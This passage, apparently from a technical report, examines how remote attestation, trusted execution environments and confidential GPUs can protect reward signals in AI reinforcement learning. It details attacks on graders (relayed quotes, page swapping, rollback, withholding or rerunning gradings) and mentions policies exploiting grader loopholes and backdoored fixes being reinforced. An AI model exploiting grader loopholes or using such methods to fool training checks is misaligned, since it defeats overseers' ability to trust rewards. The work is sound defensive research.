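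**A trustworthy mechanism.** The measuring tools must work correctly even if the software they measure is corrupt. IMA is part of the kernel, and the grader uses that same kernel to run a program written by the model being trained. A program that exploits a kernel bug can falsify every later measurement. Coker and colleagues propose moving the measuring tools into a separate virtual machine, but in 2008 they knew of no hypervisor that was both secure and flexible enough. They name this principle and comprehensive information as the hardest to satisfy.

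*Flexible Mechanisms for Remote Attestation* (Helble, Kretz et al., 2020) explains that the order of the measurements also matters. Suppose a scanning tool checks the grader's memory and the kernel checks the scanning tool. If the scan comes first, an attacker can corrupt both the grader and the tool in advance, let the tool report a clean grader, and repair the tool before the kernel checks it. If the kernel checks the tool first, the attacker has to corrupt the tool in the short interval between the two checks, which is harder.

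### Where reference values come from

The manufacturer can publish reference values for firmware because many customers run the same version, but often only the developer knows the correct hash of its own grader. If a regulator gets that value from the developer, a match shows that the developer ran the program it said it would run, but that program could still reward a hidden backdoor.

A hash identifies a program but doesn't establish whether the program is good. Parno, McCune and Perrig (2010) describe a program's identity as its code, libraries, configuration files and initial inputs, often condensed into a single hash. For the date-parser grader, this would include the script, Python, the testing tool, the time limit and the 20 tests. A reviewer who knows the program's identity can work out how it behaves.

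Someone therefore has to read the source. A reviewer of the 25-line textbook grader would check that it returns 1 only when the testing tool exits without an error, that the tests exercise the parser, and that no special input can earn a reward any other way. The reviewer can hash the script directly, because Python runs the same text that people read. But Python itself, the testing tool's compiled parts and the kernel are installed as binaries, and a reviewer who reads their source learns nothing about a binary that someone built from different source.

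A reproducible build links the reviewed source to the hash in the attestation. It turns the same source into the same file, bit for bit, every time, so the reviewer can build the source on a separate machine and compare the hashes. Ordinary builds often fail this comparison for harmless reasons, such as a date or directory name that the tools write into the output, and the reviewer can't tell from two different hashes whether the cause is a date or a backdoor. The builder has to remove such variation and record the exact version of every tool. Even then, if both parties used the same corrupted compiler, they would get the same corrupted file.

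Reward models are harder to review because no source code explains their scores. A reviewer could repeat the training, but differences in the order of parallel arithmetic will usually change the weights slightly, which changes the hash completely. In practice, the reference value for a reward model can show only that the grading machine loaded the same weights that somebody tested.

Repairing graders during a run, as Lu and colleagues do, adds work because every new version needs a review, a build and a new reference value. The verifier also has to remove the old value, or an insider could switch back to a version with a known loophole and pass every check.

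### Attesting properties instead of versions

Checking exact versions requires updating the list whenever anything changes and showing the verifier a detailed inventory of the machine's software. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed attesting a system's properties instead. Bechtold's *Property-based Remote Attestation* describes their approach as translating required properties into concrete configurations, and back, using trusted third parties, certificates and cryptographic proofs.

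An auditor could examine version 2 of the grader and sign a certificate stating that software with this hash runs every test and returns 1 only if all pass. A verifier would match the hash with the certificate and tell the regulator only that the grader has this property. Version 3 would need a new certificate, but the regulator's rule would stay the same and the developer could keep its tests private. Coker and colleagues strongly agree with the idea, but note that some of Sadeghi and Stüble's suggestions would require significant changes to the TPM or its software.

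The hardware still measures only hashes, so the property is only as reliable as the auditor who certified it. If someone later finds a loophole, the auditor has to withdraw the certificate and every verifier has to learn of the withdrawal.

The choice of properties to attest also matters. Parno, McCune and Perrig conclude that even a perfect guarantee that a program follows its intended control flow would not be enough to establish trust in it. A grader that returns 1 for everything could satisfy that guarantee, be free of memory errors and never use the network. A list of general security properties would therefore do little to establish reward integrity unless it also described how the grader computes its score.

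### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Suppose an intruder runs a doctored grader on grading machine A and also has machine B, which runs the approved software. When the verifier sends a nonce to A, A forwards it to B. B's TPM signs the nonce and B's register values, and A returns the resulting quote as its own. The certificate chain, nonce, log and reference values all pass the verifier's checks, while A keeps returning false rewards.

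Parno named this the cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The manufacturer's certificate shows that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, but not which computer contains that TPM. Parno traces the problem to the assumption that a computer truthfully reports which TPM it contains. Some TPMs also support a privacy feature that hides which chip signed a quote, which makes the attack easier.

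Disconnecting machine A from the network during the check would not solve the problem. An attacker who physically owns machine B can extract its TPM's private key and give it to the malware on A, which can then imitate that TPM offline.

Timing the answer doesn't work either. In principle a fast enough reply would prove that the TPM is nearby, but when Parno wrote, TPMs took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) adds that signing times on newer hardware still vary too much, because the method tolerates errors of only a few nanoseconds. Proximity also wouldn't identify the right machine in a data centre, where several would be within range.

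Parno proposed ways for the verifier to learn reliably which TPM is in which computer. The strongest is a special port wired directly to the TPM, but he thought its cost made it unlikely. He considered it more practical for the manufacturer to supply a hash of the TPM's public key as a string of letters and digits, which the user types into a checking device. A company that owns its grading machines can do something similar by recording each TPM's public key at installation and accepting only the recorded key for each machine.

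A company could instead certify all its machines as a group, an approach that *TEE Anchor* (2026) develops as a defence against physical attacks. This is easier to manage, but if the verifier checks only that a quote comes from the group, a tampered machine can pass by presenting a quote from an untampered one.

These checks are not enough when the developer is the suspect, because the developer supplies the list of keys and could register a clean machine that never grades anything. Proof of a machine's location, as in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), would identify the data centre but not the machine that computed the reward.

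### Binding the report to the connection

Even if the verifier knows that machine A is sound, the training software still has to know that the reward came from it. Reward messages usually travel over TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, which uses a certificate to identify the service at the other end. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, point out that a valid TLS identity and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

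They worry mainly about secrecy. An attacker could read a client's request and forward it to the genuine service, so the client gets the right answer and notices nothing. With a grader, the attacker could also change the answer, by sending the repository to the approved grader, receiving a 0 and passing back a 1.

The remedy, channel binding, ties the report to the connection. In a simple version, the grading software creates a new key pair and places a hash of the public key in the attestation report, in a field that the hardware signs along with the measurements. The training software then accepts rewards only over a connection that uses this key. Machine A can present machine B's report, but it can't open that connection without machine B's private key.

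This works only if the approved software alone can fill in that field and use the private key. On an ordinary server, an administrator can usually do both. An intruder with administrator rights on machine B could make B's TPM sign a quote containing the hash of a key that belongs to machine A. Most recent work on channel binding therefore assumes a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the administrator cannot read or change.

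The binding is still hard to get right with TEEs. Sardar (2025) analysed one proposed protocol in which the evidence was intact and fresh but not tied to the connection at any of the three levels tested. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a similar weakness in Cocos AI, a system for running AI inside TEEs. Cocos AI's attestation reports contained a short-lived key but were not tied to the TLS channel, so an attacker who extracted the key from the server could redirect the connection without the client noticing. The attacker could extract it through, for example, physical access or a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from signs such as timing.

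In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues used an automated protocol checker to test seven ways of binding an attestation report to a TLS connection during setup. All seven were insecure, including one that combined a nonce, the server's public key and a value derived from the connection. The researchers argue that the report has to include something derived from a secret that the two ends share, and they urge developers to attest after setup instead. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the genuine service, each with its own secret, so a report made for one will not match the other. The paper is an individual draft, not an IETF position, but at least one company, Privasys, switched to attesting after setup in September 2026.

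Gu and colleagues' system attests the server's fresh key material for each connection and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. A training system built this way would withhold the repository until the grader passed the check. *PRA-TLS* (2026) tests whether two TEEs are on the same machine by having each derive a secret key from the hardware. One TEE encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other decrypts it, which works only if their keys match.

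A connection can also end at the wrong machine without a relay. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found that an attacker could divert attested connections to any server running the same software in a TEE, because the protocols they studied did not verify the server's identity. One compromised TEE anywhere in the world could then undermine all such connections. Mihalcea and colleagues therefore want evidence tied to both the connection and an identifier for the particular machine, and want attestation to supplement the usual certificates, not replace them.

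A connection between training software and a grader may stay open for days, but evidence collected when it opens describes only the state at that moment. Mihalcea and colleagues recommend requesting new evidence during the connection, either periodically or before an important operation, but say this cannot entirely remove the gap between a check and the next change. Channel binding also does not show which repository the grader read before it sent a particular reward, unless the report includes hashes of the inputs.

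## Trusted execution environments and the isolation of a running grader

If an administrator alters the grader's memory after the kernel has hashed the grader's files, neither measured boot nor a fresh quote can reveal the change. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes the administrator's access to that memory. The processor encrypts it with a key that the host's software never holds, and blocks or detects attempts to change it from outside.

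A TEE also shrinks the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. On an ordinary server this includes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and its management tools, and in effect everyone with administrator rights over them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on one widely used design, places all of these outside the trusted computing base. Anyone relying on the TEE must still trust the chip maker's hardware, firmware and keys, as well as the software inside the TEE. They must also trust the company that houses the machine not to attack the hardware physically.

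### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's SGX isolates a selected part of one application, called an enclave, from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a platform that isolates individual components in this way and states that its attack surface is much smaller than a protected virtual machine's. However, a developer usually has to divide the program into a trusted part and the rest. An enclave that held only the final scoring step would have the same weakness as Flicker, because the host could change the test results before they reached the enclave.

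AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA support confidential virtual machines, which are TEEs that hold a whole operating system and its programs. The textbook grader could move into one along with Python, the testing tool and its 20 tests, probably without changes to its code. However, the trusted computing base then includes the guest kernel (the kernel inside the virtual machine) and every system library, and a bug in any of them is as exploitable as on an ordinary Linux machine.

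For a grader that runs test suites, a confidential virtual machine is more practical than an enclave. It requires trusting far more code, but it still removes the need to trust the host's administrator, which is the main reason to use a TEE.

### One launch on SEV-SNP

On AMD's server chips, a small separate processor called the AMD Secure Processor manages each launch. It runs its own firmware, and the hypervisor cannot read its internal state. It first generates a random encryption key for the new virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, which encrypts everything that leaves the chip for main memory. Two virtual machines started from the same image get different keys.

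The hypervisor then supplies the machine's initial contents one page at a time, a page being a block of 4 kilobytes. For each page, the secure processor updates a running hash. In simplified form, it computes

$$D_{\text{new}} = H(D_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{page}) \,\|\, a \,\|\, t \,\|\, v)$$

where $a$ is the address at which the guest will see the page, $t$ is the page's type, $v$ lists the access permissions, and $H$ is SHA-384. The final value is the launch digest. The rule resembles the one for extending a PCR, so the order of the pages matters as well as their contents. Unlike a TPM, the secure processor hashes the pages itself, so the host's firmware and boot loader drop out of the chain.

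In a typical launch, the digest covers the guest's firmware, the kernel and its options, a small initial file system and the processor's starting state. It does not cover disks that the guest mounts later or code that it downloads, so tests on an ordinary disk could change while the digest stayed the same. The developer can instead put the grader in the initial file system, as with measured boot, or on a read-only disk whose blocks the kernel checks against a single root hash. If that root hash is one of the kernel's options, an edit to any test changes the launch digest or makes the disk unreadable.

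#### Keeping the hypervisor from swapping pages

Encryption stops the hypervisor from reading the grader's memory, but not from moving or replacing encrypted pages. Suppose a page holds a count of 20 passes for one rollout. The hypervisor could save that page without decrypting it, wait until the grader has recorded a failure for the next rollout, and put the old page back. The grader would then read 20 passes and return a reward of 1. AMD's earlier designs, SEV and SEV-ES, had no defence against this.

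SEV-SNP adds a table that records, for every physical page, which virtual machine owns it, the guest address where it belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. The processor checks the table whenever the guest uses its private memory or the hypervisor tries to write to a guest's page. To restore the old page, the hypervisor would first have to reassign it, and reassignment always clears the guest's acceptance. When the grader next reads that address, the processor raises an exception. The guest had already accepted a page there, so it should shut down instead of accepting another.

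A guest reading its private memory therefore gets either the value it last wrote or an exception. The processor also encrypts the guest's registers whenever control passes to the hypervisor, so the administrator can't change a reward held in them either.

#### Requesting the report

Once the guest is running, its software can request an attestation report from the secure processor. The request includes 64 bytes that the guest supplies and passes through the hypervisor over an encrypted channel. The secure processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets fused into the chip and from the versions of its firmware. A firmware update therefore changes the key, and a verifier can reject signatures from versions with known flaws. AMD's certificates link the key to a master key that the verifier should already hold.

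The table lists the most useful fields of the report.

| Field | Contents | What a verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | Launch digest | Whether the virtual machine started from the approved image |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes from the guest | That software in the guest committed to a particular nonce, public key or other hash |
| HOST_DATA | Bytes from the hypervisor | Nothing about the grader by itself, since the host chose them |
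| POLICY | Rules fixed at launch | Whether debugging was off, as it must be in production |
| VMPL | Privilege level of the software that asked | Which layer inside the guest requested the report |
| REPORTED_TCB | Firmware versions used to derive the signing key | Whether the signature depends on firmware with a known flaw |
| COMMITTED_TCB | Oldest firmware the chip will return to | How far the host could roll the firmware back |
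| PLATFORM_INFO and mitigation vectors | Hardware protections and fixes in force | Whether the chip has a required protection switched on |
| CHIP_ID | Identifier of the processor | Which processor signed the report |
| ID_KEY_DIGEST | Hash of the key that authorised the launch | Who approved this image |

The signature shows only that a genuine AMD processor made the report, and an intruder could also obtain a validly signed report for a doctored grader.

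CHIP_ID helps against the cuckoo attack because a company can record which processors it owns. But some cloud providers prefer not to identify individual chips, and AMD lets them sign reports with a different kind of key whose certificate omits the identifier. A verifier that relies on a list of known machines should refuse those reports.

ID_KEY_DIGEST comes from an optional safeguard in which the image's owner signs the expected launch digest in advance and the secure processor refuses to finish launching anything else. This resembles secure boot, except that the approval also appears in the report. It could suit a developer whose graders change often, since a verifier can approve one signing key instead of a list of digests. The holder of that key could then approve a bad grader without anyone else noticing.

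Even a fresh report contains only the digest from launch. To record later events, an operator can run a virtual TPM in a small trusted module at the highest privilege level of an SEV-SNP guest, where neither the hypervisor nor the guest's kernel can tamper with it. IMA could then log each grader file inside the guest.

Intel TDX works similarly, but an Intel software module running in a protected processor mode does much of the secure processor's work. According to *PAL*M* (2026), the module's report covers the guest's image, the module itself and data from the guest. Only the same machine can check that report, so an Intel enclave converts it into a signed quote that remote verifiers can check. The MRTD field is the counterpart of the launch digest. TDX also has four registers that guest software can extend after launch, and a grader could use one to record each new version of its tests.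 Arm CCA calls its protected virtual machines realms.

### Bringing a GPU inside the boundary

The date parser's tests run on an ordinary processor, but a large reward model needs a GPU to score rollouts at a useful speed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in normal operation, administrators on the host can read and modify a GPU's memory and control registers. If a confidential virtual machine hashes the approved weights and sends them to such a GPU, an administrator could change them after they arrive, and the processor's attestation report would not show the change.

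NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is meant to prevent this. The GPU driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on secret keys with the GPU. They encrypt the data they exchange and count the messages, so a replayed message fails. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host's access to protected memory and most registers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues read the entire 16-megabyte register space of an H100. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned non-zero values, compared with 0.02% (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what all of these 1,042 fields do.

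The researchers also found that the contents of the driver's control commands were encrypted, but the pointers that mark the next command to read or write were not. A hostile host could use these pointers to repeat, reorder or omit commands. The researchers could not determine how well NVIDIA protects the path used by CUDA, the largely closed software through which a reward model would do its arithmetic. This uncertainty is important for reward integrity, and outsiders can't resolve it by reading the code.

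#### Joining the two attestations

A GPU makes its own attestation report. NVIDIA fuses a unique key into each chip, and that key certifies a second key, which signs the report. The report contains 64 measurement records for components such as firmware and settings, which a verifier compares with NVIDIA's reference values. These records don't identify the reward model, so software in the virtual machine has to hash the weights before loading them, and the processor's report has to show that the virtual machine contained the approved software.

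If a verifier checks only the processor, the GPU might not be in confidential mode. The host also controls which devices the virtual machine sees, so it could replace the GPU with a program that returns any score the host chooses. Checking only the GPU confirms that genuine hardware is running approved firmware, but the virtual machine controlling that GPU could still load a different reward model, or discard the score and return 1.

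Two valid reports can come from different machines. *Proof of Cloud* describes a mix-and-match attack that pairs TEE evidence from one machine with TPM evidence from another. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) binds the GPU's report into the user-data field of the TDX quote, so one signature covers both, and the disk stays encrypted if the check fails. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) propose deriving the GPU's nonce from the same values as the processor's. They also propose requiring a separate report from every GPU and failing the whole machine if any report fails.

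A shared nonce shows that both devices responded to the same request, but a malicious virtual machine could forward the nonce to a GPU elsewhere. The approved image should therefore check its own GPU and refuse to load the reward model until the check passes. The launch digest then covers the code that performs this check, so the verifier should check the processor's report first. *C8s* (2026) likewise treats the processor as the trust anchor for a machine with GPUs.

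### How many GPUs, and at what cost

Early software for NVIDIA's Hopper generation allowed one confidential GPU per virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a later Hopper mode that supports eight GPUs but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. Someone who tapped those links might alter a reward model's intermediate results. Blackwell encrypts the links for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA describes Rubin as its third generation with confidential computing, and TechVerda's *Nvidia's Rubin* (2026) reports that one Rubin system encrypts the links among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

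Eight B200 GPUs can hold a very large reward model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each, or nearly 1.5 terabytes across all eight. Spreading a model over several machines is harder because confidential mode prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly, which is the fast route.

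Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on one eight-GPU machine with protection on and off. Text generation lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput when they configured the software well, but 30% to 40% with standard software. On the newer B300, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured losses of 13% to 27%, even though matrix arithmetic on the B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. All three sources attribute most of the loss to moving data and commands, which better software can reduce.

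These tests used models that write text. A typical reward model reads a long rollout and returns one number, which is a less favourable case when several GPUs share the work. On eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found a performance loss of 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Most of the overhead arose when the GPUs exchanged encrypted data while reading the input, so it was a smaller share of the total work when answers were longer.

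The overhead also depends on how the GPUs divide the model. With inputs of about 32,000 tokens and answers of 256, one model lost 14.5% when pairs of GPUs split each attention calculation, while a different model that avoided such splits lost 1.9%. A reward model that fits on one GPU sends no traffic between GPUs, so it should avoid most of this overhead.

Even a 14% slowdown in grading would be tolerable in a run like that of Du and colleagues, where it would add about five seconds to a 15-minute attempt. Protecting the weight update as well would add more time, since protected eight-GPU training steps took roughly 10% to 13% longer at 16-bit precision and 24% longer in one test at 8-bit precision.

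### What goes inside with the grader

For the date parser, the confidential virtual machine should contain the guest kernel, Python, the testing tool, and the grader with its 20 tests and time limit. It should also create and keep the private key that authenticates rewards. Using a reward model would add its weights, the GPU driver and the GPU to the protected components. Everything else can stay on the host, where an administrator can still interfere with it.

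| Outside the TEE | What the host can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Change files or restore an old copy | A root hash in the launch digest, for files that never change |
| Network | Drop, delay or redirect messages | An attested connection, which exposes changes but cannot force delivery |
| Scheduler | Choose which rollouts to grade, or starve the grader of processor time | A list of expected results kept elsewhere |
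| Agent's sandbox | Change the repository before the grader receives it | Nothing in the TEE, because the grader scores whatever arrives |

The tests can stay secret from the host if they arrive on an encrypted disk and a verifier releases the key only after attestation. An administrator then can't leak them to the policy by copying the disk.

Testing the date parser also means running code that the policy wrote. If that code runs in the grader's virtual machine, the TEE doesn't isolate the grader from it, because the TEE protects only against software outside that machine. If the code runs on the host, an administrator can falsify the test results. Running it in a second confidential virtual machine would keep the administrator out of both machines, but the verifier would have to check the second one too.

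### What the host can do without touching the grader

Asad and colleagues exclude availability from SEV-SNP's guarantees, since the hypervisor can stop a guest at any time. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise put denial of service outside the scope of NVIDIA's protection. These exclusions are reasonable if the aim is secrecy, because switching a machine off doesn't reveal its data, but in reinforcement learning a missing or late reward can change what the model learns.

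A hypervisor that withholds processor time from the virtual machine can make a correct program exceed the textbook grader's time limit, and the approved grader will then return an authentic 0. Some newer AMD processors give the guest a clock that the hypervisor can't skew, but this doesn't give the program more processor time. Treating a timeout as a missing result and regrading the work on another host would be safer. Programs that never finish would eventually need a 0, perhaps after timing out on several independent hosts.

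#### Withholding selected rewards

In the date parser example, two of the eight attempts pass. Suppose one passing fix is clean and the other contains a backdoor that the tests don't detect. With all eight rewards, each passing fix has an advantage of +1.73. If the host withholds the clean fix's reward and the training software drops that rollout, the backdoored fix is the only success among seven, and its advantage rises to +2.45. Training then reinforces the backdoor more strongly and the clean fix not at all, although every reward the training software received was genuine.

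The host can do this without decrypting any rewards, because it runs the sandbox and can read the repositories to decide which ones to lose. Delaying results works equally well if the training software discards those that arrive after a deadline. A few such losses could easily pass for ordinary infrastructure failures.

#### Restarts and rollback

SEV-SNP's page-ownership table prevents the hypervisor from restoring old memory to a running guest, but it does not protect the disk. In a rollback, an administrator stops the virtual machine and restarts it with an older copy of its encrypted disk, which decrypts correctly because the guest wrote it.

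If the grader loads its tests from that disk, a rollback could bring back version 1 and the loophole that version 2 closed. The policy would then earn rewards for exploiting the loophole again. If the tests are instead part of the measured image, a verifier that has removed version 1's launch digest from its reference values will reject the old version. A rollback can also erase the grader's records, such as a list of rollouts it has already scored.

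#### Running the grader until it gives the right answer

Losing that list makes selective reruns possible. Rerunning a grader that always gives the same score for the same repository achieves nothing. But some tests pass or fail depending on timing, and some reward models make random choices while they score. If a wrong fix passes with probability $q$ on each run, the chance of at least one pass in $k$ runs is

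$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, the chance of at least one pass is about 88%. At 36 seconds per run, all 20 runs take 12 minutes, and if any of them passes, the host can deliver that result with a valid attestation report. If the host did this often enough, training would teach the policy to write programs that pass unreliably, or to produce whatever other outputs the attacker chose to rerun.

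Encrypting the rewards makes it harder for the host to select among runs, because it can't see which ones passed. The host can still see how long each run took, and a testing tool that stops at the first failure often finishes sooner when a program fails. The training software can fix the seed for a reward model's random numbers, which removes one source of variation but not the effects of timing.

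Reruns and missing results are easier to catch from the training side. The training software can fix the list of rollouts before grading begins, require one result for each, and flag missing results for investigation instead of dropping those rollouts. If the grader creates a new private key in memory each time it starts, it must present a new public key and a new attestation report after a restart. The training software can then detect that a result came from a restarted grader and have the rollout regraded elsewhere.

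These checks help against an intruder on the grading host, but not against a developer that also runs the training software and can ignore any gaps they reveal. A regulator would need someone outside the company to hold a list of the rollouts, made before grading, so that the developer couldn't later remove the ones whose rewards it disliked.

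## Binding a reward to its inputs and to the weight update

A grader in a confidential virtual machine might score 1,000 rollouts after a single launch. The launch digest in its attestation report is the same for all 1,000, and would be the same if the grader had scored nothing. If the training records show a reward of 1 for rollout 3 of task 4117, the launch report is not enough to confirm that the grader returned that reward. An attested connection protects the reward in transit, but not once it is in a buffer on the training side, and it leaves nothing for an auditor to check months later.

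*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar objection to TEE-based training systems. It argues that a measurement taken at deployment is hard to relate to the final model, because it can't show whether someone skipped a data-cleaning step in a particular round.

### Putting the reward in the report

With input binding, the grader places hashes of its inputs and output inside the attestation report. For one reward,

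$$\text{report} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(k;\; P,\; H(x, c, r),\; n\big)$$

where $k$ is the hardware's signing key, $P$ is the program hash (on SEV-SNP, the launch digest), $x$ is the rollout, $c$ is the grader's settings, $r$ is the reward and $n$ is a nonce from the training software. The grader computes $H(x, c, r)$ when it finishes, and the hardware signs whatever value the grader supplies. On SEV-SNP, the 64 bytes that a guest can add to its report are just enough for a SHA-256 hash and a 32-byte nonce.

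The toy hash from the boot example, $f(p, m) = (31p + m) \bmod 97$, shows how this works. Suppose the approved launch digest is 33, rollout 3 has a fingerprint of 58, the time limit is 3 seconds and the reward is 0. Hashing the last three values in order, starting from 0, gives 58, then 55, then 56. The training software sent the nonce 5821 along with the repository, so the hardware signs 33, 56 and 5821. The training software repeats the calculation with its own copy of the rollout, the settings it expects and the reward it received, and compares the result with the signed 56.

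| Interference | Signed value | Value the training software computes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 56 |
| Someone changes the reward to 1 after grading | 56 | 57 |
| The host gives the grader a different rollout, with fingerprint 61 | 29 | 56 |
| The host cuts the time limit to 1 second | 91 | 56 |
| The host runs a doctored grader | Any value, but the launch digest is not 33 | 56 |
| The host discards the report | None | None |
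| The host reruns the grader until it returns 1 | 57, from a genuine run | 57 |

The comparison is useful only if the training software uses its own copy of the rollout. If it takes the rollout from the same message as the reward, an intruder can substitute a different rollout along with its genuine report.

The rollout should include both the final repository and the text the policy wrote, because the grader reads only the repository, the weight update uses the text, and the two can come from different rollouts. Whether either is a true record of what the policy did is a separate problem. The hash also needs a label for each field. Without labels, task 41, rollout 173 and task 411, rollout 73 would both enter the hash as "41173".

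The hash can also reveal the reward. On Intel TDX, the host carries the report to the enclave that signs it, so the host sees the hash. If the reward is either 0 or 1, a host that knows the rollout and the settings can hash them with each value and see which result matches, even if the grader encrypts the reward. It could then discard results based on their reward. The grader can prevent this by including a secret random number in the hashed data and sending that number, encrypted, to the training software.

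#### One signature per reward, or fewer

*PAL*M* reports that producing the attestation evidence for a processor and a GPU took about 0.7 to 1.6 seconds in its tests. This adds little to 36 seconds of testing, but it could easily be longer than a reward model needs to score a short answer.

The grader could instead sign each reward with the private key it creates at launch. This is fast and needs only one hardware report, but the key sits in the virtual machine's memory. Guo and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts such a key through a side channel can forge any number of statements, so in their design the hardware signs every record with a key that software never holds.

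A compromise is to bind a whole group of rewards in one hardware report. A single signature could cover all eight attempts at the date parser, adding perhaps a fifth of a second per attempt. It would also fix which eight rollouts belong together, which matters when the training software calculates advantages.

#### Recomputing the reward

Some graders don't need hardware evidence for each reward. In Ghosh's system, the reward is a deterministic function of a signed record of the episode, so anyone with the record can recompute it offline. An auditor who had the date parser's repository and its 20 tests could rerun the approved grader in about 36 seconds, without trusting the grading host. Input binding is more valuable when the auditor isn't allowed to see the tests, when there are too many rewards to recompute, or when a reward model gives slightly different scores on different hardware.

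Ghosh's system gives a reward of 0 to any record that fails verification, which is sensible only if nothing but the policy could have damaged the record.

### Omitted and repeated gradings

The last two rows of the table describe attacks that input binding doesn't stop. Guo and colleagues describe each of their signed records as proof that "at least one execution" of the code produced the stated output from the stated inputs, so the code may have run 19 other times with a different output.

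A serial number in each report helps the training software detect discarded reports and repeated grading. If the grader numbers its reports from 1 to 8 and the host discards the fifth, the software will detect the gap. If the host grades rollout 3 three times, it uses up three numbers. But a restart or rollback could reset a counter inside the virtual machine, so the counter has to be kept elsewhere, such as on a machine the host doesn't control.

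An append-only log is a more complete record. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who holds a recent hash can detect whether an earlier entry was removed or altered. But the host can still withhold results selectively, because the log can't show a result that never reached it.

The grader can fix this by registering each attempt ("task 4117, rollout 3, attempt 1") with the log and waiting for a signed receipt before it starts. Twenty reruns would then leave 20 registrations. If the host stopped the grader halfway, the log would contain a registration without a result, which the training software could investigate. The grader would also have to check the receipt inside the TEE, since otherwise the host could forge one.

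#### Legitimate omissions

A log will contain gaps even if nobody is cheating. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a training pipeline for a coding agent. The developers tested 14,601 task environments in advance and marked 6.9% of instances as invalid, including 5.9% that failed the check on their own starting state. The pipeline records a reason for each exclusion and retries intermittent infrastructure errors a limited number of times. If an environment fails its starting check during training, the pipeline drops the attempt instead of giving the policy a reward of 0.

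An auditor therefore needs the exclusion rule as well as the list of exclusions. Some reasons for exclusion are easy to check. For example, a broken environment should fail again when the auditor starts it. A past network error can't be reproduced, so it gives an attacker a better excuse. To test for this, the auditor can regrade a sample of the rollouts that the pipeline dropped for such reasons. If the errors were accidental, the pass rate should be roughly the same as for other attempts at the same tasks. Regrading requires the developer to keep the repositories of dropped rollouts too.

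#### Choosing the task

A dishonest worker could also select which tasks to attempt. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, faced this problem when they used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on computers that outsiders contributed. They stopped workers from choosing easy tasks by deriving the random seed for the choice from known values:

$$\text{seed} = \text{node address} \times \text{step} + \text{submissions so far in this step}$$

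A validator can repeat the calculation to check that the worker used the right tasks. But the counter increases only when the worker submits an answer, so a worker that privately generated ten answers to a task and submitted the best one would presumably keep the same seed. Registering each attempt before it starts would make this harder, but only if the worker's machine runs software that the validator can verify through attestation.

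### Binding a model's score in practice

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that binds the result of a safety benchmark to the model and the test. They wanted it to work even if the developer won't share the model's weights and the auditor won't share the questions.

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer can first have a TEE compress it. The TEE attests the hashes of the original and the compressed model together.
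2. A new TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation report that contains the public key. The developer and the auditor check the report, then encrypt the model and the audit files for that key.
3. The TEE runs the audit in a sandbox and publishes the overall score and an attestation in a public log.
4. When someone later uses the model, another TEE checks the model's hash against the audited one and returns each answer with an attestation that also covers the score.

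An attested grader would work in much the same way, with a rollout in place of the benchmark and a reward in place of the overall score. According to the text, the audit's attestation binds the result, but the attestation call in the printed pseudocode covers only the hashes of the model and the audit, and the TEE publishes the score separately. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would let someone replace the score and keep a valid attestation. The printed protocols also omit replay protection, which the researchers say a real system needs.

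The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, reduced to 4-bit precision, in an Amazon Nitro enclave. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic requests.

| Setup | Dollars per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | 2.61 | 2.04 |
| L40S GPU, 16-bit precision | 0.12 | 202 |

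Schnabl and colleagues give the cost of their system as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure is right, but the second is 2.61 divided by 0.12, which compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because the language model ran without a GPU. The enclave itself reduced speed by only 10%, and it cost roughly twice as much as the ordinary processor mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Now that confidential GPUs are available, these figures are a poor guide to the cost of an attested reward model.

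### Large inputs in any order

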